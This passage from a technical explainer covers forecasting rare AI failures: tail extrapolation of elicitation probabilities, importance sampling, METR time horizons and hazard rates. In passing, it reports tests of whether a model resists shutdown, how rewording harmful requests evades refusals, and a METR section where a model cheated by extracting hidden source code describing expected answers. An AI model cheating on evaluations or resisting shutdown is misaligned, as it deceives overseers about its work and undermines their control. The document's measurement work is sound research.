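Jones and colleagues print the formula with log n − b instead of log n + b, but the minus sign does not follow from the preceding equation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a later analysis of the method, gives the formula with the plus sign.

To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses two points instead of ten.

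| Queries | p | ψ | log S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.01 | −1.527 | −4.605 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.05 | −1.097 | −6.908 |

The slope is a = −2.303 / 0.430 = −5.355, and the intercept is b = −4.605 − 5.355 × 1.527 = −12.783. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.513, so

q = −(11.513 − 12.783) / (−5.355) = −0.237,

and Q(100,000) = exp(−exp(0.237)) = 0.28. The wrong sign would give 0.99. It would also give 0.96 for the top 1%, where the measured value is 0.01, so checking the formula against the fitted points exposes the mistake. It is probably only a misprint, because the published forecasts are far too accurate to have come from it.

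On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, here 0.65. Three successive tenfold increases therefore take −log p from 4.61 to 3.00, 1.95 and then 1.27, and the probability rises from 1% to 5%, 14% and then 28%.

### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities, shown here for 100,000 queries in the example.

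| Measure | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among the n queries | 28% |
| Behaviour frequency | The fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, here 50% | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once | Nearly 100% |

To find the behaviour frequency, the developer starts with a probability and uses the line to find log S. A probability of 50% has a score of 0.367, so log S is −5.355 × 0.367 − 12.783 = −14.75, and S is about 1 query in 2.5 million.

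The aggregate risk depends on the whole distribution of elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues simulate it by drawing n probabilities at random, using the test results for ordinary queries and the fitted line for queries beyond the test's range. They then apply the formula for the probability of at least one failure in n different queries.

The three measures can differ greatly. In the earlier example of a million uses that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and the behaviour frequency is zero, but the aggregate risk is nearly 100%. Aggregate risk matters most when a single failure would be a disaster, while worst-query risk matters more when users can share and repeat a query that causes a failure.

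Worst-query risk also varies by chance, because it depends on which queries users send. If the line in the example were exactly right, the highest risk among 100,000 queries would have a 95% chance of falling between 20% and 53%. It would exceed the forecast of 28% in 63% of deployments. The forecast is the level that one in n queries reaches on average, so the chance that none of n queries reaches it is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% when n is large.

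### How accurate the forecasts were

For their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, all seeking information that a chatbot should refuse to give. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. They fitted the line to a set of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the worst result in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

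A second group of tests looked at misaligned actions and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. With each of about 100,000 system prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about matters such as whether to resist being shut down.

The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores, which makes −log p log-normal. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

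| Test | Measure | Tail line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse | Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse | Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions | Worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions | Behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The tail line was better on every row, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of 50. In the misuse tests, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average to raise the overall average to 1.7. The tail line's average error fell from 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The log-normal method barely improved with more data, because ordinary queries dominate its fit.

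The errors for misaligned actions are small partly because some system prompts had already made the model likely to choose the misaligned answer during the test. When no prompt had raised that probability above 50%, the error rose to 0.19 for the tail line and 0.28 for the log-normal method.

The tail line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of the misuse forecasts, and the log-normal method did so in 72%. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with 50% for an unbiased method. But the tail line forecasts Q(n), and the worst query would exceed even a perfect forecast of Q(n) 63% of the time. The tail line therefore overestimates more than the comparison with 50% suggests.

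Schwarzer and Niekum explain part of this bias. The highest test score is, on average, rarer than its plotting position of 1/(m + 1) implies, and so, to a lesser extent, are the scores below it. The scores therefore appear to climb faster than they do. Other plotting positions can remove the average bias for an exactly straight tail, but they can't remove the noise.

Most of these tests used the probability of a fixed text, which misses harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key piece of information. The average error in forecasts of worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. But the deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and measuring the elicitation probabilities took at least a million answers.

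### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

Sampling is expensive because most of the answers are safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They sample answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If hᵢ is 1 when answer i is harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

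p ≈ (1/k) Σ wᵢhᵢ, where wᵢ = (probability of answer i under the real model) / (its probability under the altered model).

Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives one in 5. If every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model, 500 samples contain about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimated rate of harmful answers for the real model is then (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the real model, the developer would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

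In practice the weights vary, and if the two models differ too much, a few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues create the altered model by shifting the real model's internal activations away from refusal. To keep it close to the real model, they can blend the two models' word probabilities, or use the altered model only for the start of an answer. They choose the settings using a tenth of the queries.

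One study tested five models with up to 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests from a public test set, without jailbreaks. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Testing a single answer per request is therefore a poor measure of risk under repeated use.

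Importance sampling with 1,000 samples generally agreed with direct sampling with 10,000, and Angell and colleagues report that it was 10 to 20 times more efficient across their tests. The comparison excludes queries for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, so it cannot confirm the smallest estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion.

Their forecast test is much less demanding than those of Jones and colleagues. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, then split the 7,725 rewordings at random into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. If F(τ) is the fraction of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the forecast chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

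1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 3 of 1,000 evaluation queries exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 500 new queries will exceed it is 1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰ = 78%. Forecasts made this way were close to the observed results. But the formula uses only the measured distribution, so if no evaluation query exceeds the threshold, it gives a chance of zero however many new queries there are. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both. The test supports using the new estimates as inputs to a forecast, but it does not show that a hundredfold extrapolation from them would be accurate.

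The method also needs access to the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs only the model's responses. It generates random prompts, keeps the fraction with the most extreme responses, creates variations of those and repeats. If two rounds each keep the top 10% of prompts, and 30% of the final prompts produce responses past the limit that defines a failure, the estimated failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. The paper applies the method to excessively long and repetitive responses, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, so the results can be used to compare models under the same conditions but not to estimate how often real users will see a failure.

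### What breaks the forecast

A straight-line forecast will be wrong if the tail is not of the type it assumes. It will be too low if the scores climb faster and faster as queries get rarer, and too high if they level off. In the example, the score rises by 0.43 between the top 1% and the top 0.1%. If the next two rises were 0.53 and 0.63, the top 0.001% would start at 39% instead of the 28% that the straight line forecasts, and if they were 0.33 and 0.23, it would start at 18%.

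Even if the tail is exactly straight, a slope estimated from the scores of only ten extreme queries has a standard error of about 1/√10, or 32%. With the top 0.1% fixed at a probability of 5%, an error of that size moves the forecast to 19% or 38%, depending on its direction. Using 50 scores would cut the standard error to 14%, but those scores reach further into the ordinary queries, where the line may no longer fit.

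A more serious problem is a rare kind of query that the test misses. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such queries, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. The worst-query risk in deployment is then at least 90%, and the developer could not predict this from the scores of the other queries.

Real prompts seem to cause this kind of underestimate. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In the misuse tests, where a single set of instructions produced all the queries on a topic, forecasts were usually too high. Real prompts are more varied,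 so a small test is more likely to contain nothing like the worst ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself to make the forecast more accurate. On new sets of toxic prompts, one version of this training cut the squared forecast error for a small model by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model. They warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, so the developer should also check it with measures not used in training.

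**Scoring errors.** An automatic grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers makes every query appear to have an elicitation probability of at least about 1%. A grader that misses half of the harmful answers makes the risk look lower than it is. If the measured 1% and 5% in the example were really 2% and 10%, the line would give 45% for the top 0.001%.

Small samples also distort the tail, even with a perfect grader. Suppose all 1,000 queries have an elicitation probability of exactly 1%, and the developer samples 100 answers to each. The highest estimate will usually be 5% or 6%, because it comes from the query that happened to produce the most bad answers. A line through the top estimates would then slope upward even though the true probabilities are all equal. To avoid this, the developer can use the first samples to pick the riskiest queries, then estimate their probabilities from fresh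 samples only. Each of the ten highest queries needs at least one bad answer in its sample, because a query with none has an estimated score of minus infinity.

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but people who get a refusal can reword their requests. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording could change the elicitation probability by several powers of ten. They sampled 100 answers to each of 100 requests, first in the original wording and then in the most dangerous of the 25 rewordings. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. A forecast based on first attempts would miss this increase. Jones and colleagues suggest refitting the line on live queries after release, which would pick up new wordings once users start sending them.

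### Testing the forecast on a subsample

Before relying on the method, a developer can test it on held-out queries. With 1,000 scored queries, they can fit the line to a random 100, forecast the highest score among the other 900, compare the forecast with the measured value, and repeat with many random splits. Schwarzer and Niekum average over 200 splits in some of their experiments. The developer can use each split to check forecasts for several deployment sizes, because the highest of 900 scores corresponds to one query in 900 and the third highest to about one in 300.

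In the invented test, the top 10% of queries start at a probability of 0.01% and the top 1% start at 1%, so −log p halves from 9.21 to 4.61. Another halving would put the start of the top 0.1% at 10%, but the measured value is 5%. The score rose by 0.69 over the first tenfold step and by 0.43 over the second. If the rises keep shrinking by the same ratio, the top 0.001% will start at 14%, half the original forecast. But the measured 5% comes from a single query, so the developer should replace the line only if the same bend appears across many splits or in a larger test.

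The developer also has to decide how to score the errors. An average of errors in powers of ten treats a forecast that is ten times too low the same as one that is ten times too high, and it breaks down if a method forecasts zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of scoring rules that stay finite at zero and let the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. One existing rule that their family includes as a limiting case gives a forecast p of a true probability q the penalty

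q/p − log(q/p) − 1.

This penalty is 6.7 if the forecast is ten times too low and 1.4 if it is ten times too high. In experiments on very small language models, one of two estimation methods tended to overestimate and did better when underestimates were penalised heavily, while the other usually did better when both kinds of error were penalised equally.

Subsample tests are easier than the real forecast because they extrapolate less. If a developer fits a forecast to 100 queries and checks it against 900 others, the extrapolation is only ninefold. To test a hundredfold extrapolation from 100 fitted queries, the developer needs another 10,000 scored queries. Repeating the split does not make up for this, because the same worst query is among the 900 held-out queries 90% of the time.

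The other difference is that a random subsample contains the same kinds of query as the rest of the test. A harder check is to leave out a whole kind, such as one topic, one group of users or every rewording of a request, and forecast the worst query in the full test. Schwarzer and Niekum ran a similar check with a model that had to keep a password secret. When they fitted the line only to the mildest family of attacks and forecast the others, the squared error was 4.5 times as large as with random splits.

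## Estimating failure over the length of a task

Forecasts from elicitation probabilities treat each query as one chance to fail. An AI agent that works on a task for hours has many chances to fail in a single run, so task length is also a form of exposure. If an analyst knew the agent's hazard at every point of a run, S(t) = exp(−Λ(t)) would give its chance of finishing a task of length t. Evaluators usually have only a pass or fail for each run on tasks of different lengths, often with no record of when a failed run went wrong, so they try to estimate the hazard from success rates.

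If the hazard falls during a task, supervising an agent is most useful at the start of a run. If the hazard rises because mistakes build up, it helps more to split the task into shorter runs and check the work after each one.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes half the time. The unit of exposure is therefore a human-minute, not a minute of the agent's running time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

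METR's current test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each agent several times on each task and fits the log-logistic curve

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where S(t) is the success rate on tasks of human time t, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. On this curve, the log-odds of success fall in a straight line against log t. With h = 1 hour and β = 0.8, the agent succeeds on 75% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 11 minutes.

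Counterintuitively, failures on very short tasks can raise the estimate of h. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve was shallow because it had to fit failures on easy tasks, so it also declined slowly on long tasks. METR also tried other reasonable curves, and this model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between them.

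### From a constant hazard to a falling one

A simpler curve fits about as well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard per human-minute. Its success rate is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

and h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would happen if a task consisted of many steps in a row and failing any of them ruined the whole. The curve also predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

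Hamilton (2026) then fitted the Weibull survival curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), which lets the hazard change during a task. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. κ was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for human test-takers. At κ = 0.6, doubling the length of a task multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^0.6 = 1.52, so the second half of a task adds about half as much hazard as the first.

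Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. METR's own curve also implies a declining hazard if we read it as a survival curve. Its hazard is β(1 − S(t))/t, which in the example above is 1.3% per human-minute at 15 minutes, 0.67% at one hour and 0.25% at four hours.

The three curves below all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

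| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 11 minutes | 12 seconds | 25% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |

Neither the Weibull nor the log-logistic distribution fits the data better overall. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven AI models and the log-logistic for seven others. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, because in his comparison the Weibull estimate was a twentieth of the log-logistic one.

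### Why the curve cannot show the direction of the hazard

Each task in METR's suite has one length, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per human-hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1. The last column is the hazard an analyst would calculate from the overall success rate, averaged over the interval since the row above.

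| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success | Apparent hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.45 |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 0.29 |
| 4 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% | 0.16 |
| 8 hours | 45% | 0.03% | 22% | 0.11 |

The apparent hazard falls by three-quarters, even though the agent's hazard is constant within each task. By four hours the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so the extra failures on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easy ones. This is the same frailty effect as in the vehicle example, but it comes from differences between tasks instead of between vehicles.

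With a continuous range of difficulty, the match to METR's curve can be exact. If tasks have constant hazards λ that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average success rate at length t is

∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−hλ) dλ = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h),

which is the log-logistic curve with β = 1.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, generalises this. In Zhao's model, each task has a cumulative hazard of

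Z × (t/s)^k,

where Z is the task's difficulty and k, the same for every task, sets whether the hazard falls (k below 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1) during a task. A log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any k that is at least β, given a suitable spread of difficulty. If β is 0.8, then k could be 0.8, 1 or 2, and testing more tasks once each would never narrow it down. Only a β above 1 would rule out a constant or falling hazard.

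An analyst can check whether β is at most 1 from two published numbers, because this is true exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its β is very close to 1.

The Weibull fits have the same limitation, and a κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. Ord warned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that mixing easy and hard tasks could make the hazard appear to fall. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards but widely varying difficulty, the fitted κ was 0.53. Hazards may still fall, but the fits are not evidence that they do.

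It also weakens the comparison with people. The human curve pools people of different ability, which lowers κ, while each AI curve covers a single model. The gap between 0.37 and 0.6 may therefore reflect this pooling as well as any human advantage in recovering from mistakes.

### What repeated runs add

Two runs of the same task face the same difficulty, so how often they agree shows how much tasks differ in difficulty. In the two-group example, the agent succeeds on 34% of four-hour tasks. If all of those tasks were equally hard, two runs would both succeed 12% of the time. Because the example mixes easy and hard tasks, both runs succeed on 45% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, which comes to 22% overall.

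That 22% is also the success rate of a single run at eight hours. With a constant hazard, two four-hour runs of a task contain as much hazard as one eight-hour run, so the two success rates have to match. For other values of k, squaring a task's success probability gives

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k),

so the chance that two runs of length t both succeed equals the single-run success rate at length 2^(1/k) × t. The table applies this at the 50% horizon with β = 0.8.

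| Hazard during a task | k | Length at which one run does as well as two | Chance that both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.8 | 2.38 × h | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 2 × h | 36% |
| Rises | 2 | 1.41 × h | 43% |

All three rows have the same single-run curve. Strong agreement between runs means tasks differ a lot in difficulty, which by itself would make the curve very shallow. If the observed curve is steeper than that, the hazard within each task must be rising.

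Repeated runs of the same task by current agents often have the same result. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. If runs of the mixed tasks succeed half the time on average, two runs of a randomly chosen task both succeed roughly 40% to 44% of the time. With β = 0.8, that corresponds to a k between about 1.4 and 2.5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that across all the agents, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with the roughly 60% expected if success depended only on the agent and the task's human time.

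Strong agreement also makes retries less useful, just as consistent mistakes on test questions do. In the two-group example, retrying every failed run once raises success on four-hour tasks from 34% to 46%. If all the tasks were equally hard, it would raise success to 57%.

### Two releases of METR's data

Zhao applied the repeated-run method to METR's two public data releases, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and TH1.1 with 228. The method estimates 1/k, which is below 1 when the hazard rises and above 1 when it falls. In the analyses that Zhao treats as formal evidence, no model has a 95% interval entirely above 1, so the repeated runs provide no support for falling hazards.

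Whether they show rising hazards depends on the release. The table shows how many models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes have an interval entirely below 1.

| Runs and tasks used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people completed under timed conditions | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | No usable estimates | 0 of 6 |

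For GPT-5, pairs from different batches give a 1/k of 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54) in TH1.0 and 0.45 (interval 0.23 to 0.82) in TH1.1, which correspond to a k of 3.3 and 2.2. For Claude Opus 4.6, which appears only in TH1.1, the estimate of 1/k is 0.57 and the interval just includes 1. The two releases share 155 tasks, so their agreement on GPT-5 is not independent confirmation.

The bottom two rows are the main reason for doubt. When METR (2026) introduced the larger suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. Smaller samples widen the intervals in those rows, but the estimates also change. The median 1/k across eligible TH1.1 models is 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with only the tasks whose human times were measured, and 0.98 with only those whose times were estimated. The last figure covers 13 models and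 the other two cover 20, so the three are not strictly comparable. But if both kinds of task followed one curve with the same k, the combined estimate should fall between the other two, and it is lower than both. Part of the apparent rise may therefore come from combining tasks whose lengths METR established in different ways. Zhao names the mix of tasks and errors in human times as possible causes but could not identify either as the cause.

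### The assumptions behind the estimate

The method requires runs of a task to be independent once its difficulty is fixed. If runs launched together share a server fault, they will fail together, and the extra agreement looks like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches, started at least an hour apart. This removes the effect of faults shared within a batch, but not of those that persist across batches, such as a broken task. The leftover correlation between runs would have to be at least 0.57 to bring the estimates for the leading TH1.0 models up to 1. Zhao's test for extra correlation within batches was too imprecise to rule out a correlation that large for these models, so the comparison between batches is more reliable.

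The spread of difficulty also has to be the same at every length, which Nguyen and Fithian give reason to doubt. They estimated how hard each task is for AI from the results, and found that difficulty barely increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If this pattern reflected the hazard within a task, agents would almost stop failing after the second minute and start again after the thirtieth. More plausibly, the suite's 30-minute tasks happen to be of easier kinds. Likewise, if its longest tasks are of harder kinds, the hazard will seem to rise.

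Even with both conditions met, k describes how the risk of failure changes during a task only if long tasks behave like extended short ones, so that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as risky as a comparable one-hour task. Otherwise, a k above 1 may mean only that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time humans need. METR's data cannot show whether long tasks behave this way, because no task appears at two lengths.

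Errors in human times probably bias the result in the other direction. METR estimates that 80% of human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of its own estimates are within a factor of 4. If these errors are random noise around the true length, they flatten the success curve and raise 1/k, so correcting them would strengthen the case for rising hazards.

Zhao's test of whether the hazard rises or falls also assumes that the log-logistic curve is correct, and a version without that assumption was too imprecise to be informative. The paper is a preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code. The evidence is strong enough that falling hazards can no longer be considered established, but too weak to justify plans that assume hazards rise.

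### How the scoring of cheating moves the curve

The horizon also depends on what counts as a failure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

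| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and METR already regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with this task suite.

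How cheating is scored can greatly affect the estimated horizon. In an invented example, an agent does ten runs of 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (4 of 7) if the cheating runs are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. With β fixed at 0.8, a success rate S on these tasks implies a horizon of 16 × (S/(1 − S))^1.25 hours, which gives 9.6, 23 and 46 hours respectively. The curve is so shallow that a 30-point difference in success rate changes the horizon almost fivefold.

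How to score runs in which the agent cheats depends on what the estimate is for. A customer who needs legitimate work should count cheating as failure. Excluding cheating runs is meant to estimate what the agent could do if it never cheated, but it assumes that those runs would otherwise have gone like the rest. If agents cheat mostly on tasks they can't do, the resulting horizon is too long. Counting cheating as success gives the horizon that an evaluator would report if they didn't check for cheating. Someone studying unauthorised actions should treat cheating as the failure and measure its rate separately. METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat, so a rate measured in one test may not apply elsewhere.

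Cheating can distort the repeated-run estimate too. If an exploit works every time on a task, the runs all pass or all fail, depending on whether cheating is scored as success. Either result raises the agreement between runs and makes the hazard seem to rise.

### What data to collect

An evaluator can improve the repeated-run method without inventing new tasks. Spreading each task's runs over several batches reduces the effect of shared faults. The evaluator should choose the number of runs before seeing any results, since rerunning hard tasks more often can bias the estimate. Tasks that every model or no model solves should stay in the data. In one of Zhao's calculations, dropping them raised 1/k from 1 to 1.69, which would make a constant hazard look like it was falling. The long tasks also need measured human times. Each record should show whether the agent cheated or ran out of its token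 budget, because too small a budget causes failures mainly on long tasks.

Adding tasks helps more than adding runs per task. Distinguishing a k of 2 from a k of 1 when β is 0.8 requires telling 43% from 36%. Doing so with 80% power takes roughly 400 tasks near the 50% horizon with two runs each, even if the single-run curve is already known. Unlimited runs per task would only reduce this to about 200 tasks, close to the size of METR's whole suite.

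Measuring how the hazard changes within a task requires testing the same task at several lengths, as Zhao recommends. An evaluator could take an eight-hour task, add scoring points after the first one, two and four hours of human work, and run the agent many times. If the agent reaches the first point 90% of the time, its success rates at the later points show whether the hazard then rises or falls.

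| Hazard during the task | Success at 1 hour | At 2 hours | At 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls, k = 0.6 | 90% | 85% | 79% |
| Constant, k = 1 | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| Rises, k = 1.5 | 90% | 74% | 43% |

Differences between tasks cannot produce this pattern, because each row describes a single task. To combine tasks, the analyst should calculate −ln(success rate) at each point within each task and check whether it doubles when the length doubles. Averaging the success rates first would mix easy and hard tasks again. To test directly whether errors build up, the evaluator can also insert the same mistake at different points of a run and measure how often the agent recovers.

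## When the system and its use change during measurement

Running one task at several lengths reveals the hazard only if the agent, its tools and the grading stay the same throughout. Over months of deployment, or across several generations of models, they usually change together. More records then give a more precise average over different conditions, but they may never show which change altered the failure rate.

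### Compute and release date

Developers have generally trained each new generation of models with more compute, but over the same years they have also changed their training methods, safeguards and tools, and different people have started using the models. If a curve is fitted against compute alone, the estimated effect of compute includes the effects of all these other changes. In the invented example below, each model comes out a year after the last and uses ten times the compute.

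| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Failures per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 10²³ | 40 |
| B | 2024 | 10²⁴ | 20 |
| C | 2025 | 10²⁵ | 10 |
| D | 2026 | 10²⁶ | 5 |

Three explanations fit these rates perfectly. The last three columns give their forecasts for the next model, in failures per 1,000 runs.

| Explanation | Effect of 10× compute | Effect of a year | 10× compute, a year after D | 10× compute, same day as D | 100× compute, a year after D |
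|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only compute matters | × 0.5 | None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Only the date matters | None | × 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Compute does harm, which other progress hides | × 1.5 | × 0.33 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

The three explanations predict the same failure rates unless the developer scales up faster than before. Even whether more training compute raises or lowers the failure rate is unknown. No number of additional runs of the four models would settle this, and neither would holding out model D, because every explanation predicts its failure rate exactly.

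Real release schedules are less regular, which makes the effects of compute and date slightly easier to separate. If log compute and release date have correlation c across models, the variance of each estimated slope grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c²). At c = 0.95 the factor is about 10, so the analyst needs roughly ten times as many models for the same precision as if compute and date were uncorrelated.

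### Age, release date and calendar date

Records from deployment add another clock. A model's failure rate may depend on its age, because users learn its weaknesses. It may depend on the calendar date, because a new kind of attack can affect every model at once. It may also depend on the release date, because newer models are built differently. Write a for age, t for calendar date and r for release date, and suppose each has a straight-line effect:

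log rate = μ + αa + βt + γr.

But calendar date is always release date plus age, so a + r − t = 0. Adding any multiple k of zero changes nothing:

αa + βt + γr = (α + k)a + (β − k)t + (γ + k)r.

Changing k changes the three trends but leaves the failure rates the same. The data therefore determine only certain combinations of the trends. For example, they determine α + β, the trend in one model's failure rate as it ages, and β + γ, the trend across new models measured at the same age.

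Suppose each model's failure rate falls by 20% a year after release, and each year's new model starts 40% below the previous year's. All three rows below fit these assumptions.

| Change per year of calendar date | Change per year of age | Change per year of release date |
|---|---|---|
| +25% | −36% | −52% |
| None | −20% | −40% |
| −20% | None | −25% |

In the top row, conditions are becoming more hostile, but improvements in each new model more than make up for it. In the bottom row, conditions are getting easier, so the developer deserves less of the credit.

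Curvature is different. Let g(t) be the effect of the calendar date, now free to bend. Take an old model and a new one released a year later, and measure both at release and after one year. If age affects both models alike, then

(change in the new model's log rate) − (change in the old model's log rate) = g(2) − 2g(1) + g(0),

with time in years from the old model's release. The effects of age and release date cancel. The right-hand side is zero for any straight line, so whatever remains is a bend in the date effect. Subtracting that bend from the bend in a single model's record then gives the bend due to age.

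For example, suppose the old model goes from 20 to 16 failures per million queries in its first year, and the new one from 12 to 14.4. The difference between their log changes is ln 1.2 − ln 0.8 = ln 1.5, so the factor by which the date effect multiplied rates was 1.5 times as large in the second year as in the first. The date effect could have been flat and then risen by 50%, or fallen by a third and then levelled off. The analyst can show that it curved upwards, but not that it changed direction.

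### Data that separate the trends

One way to separate these explanations is to compare models of different sizes that were released together. If model D had a sibling trained with a tenth of the compute, the sibling would fail 10 times per 1,000 runs if only compute matters, 5 times if only the date matters and 3.3 times under the third explanation. The siblings should differ in little besides compute, but developers often train small models partly on the outputs of larger ones, which could give the small model some of the benefit of the larger model's compute.

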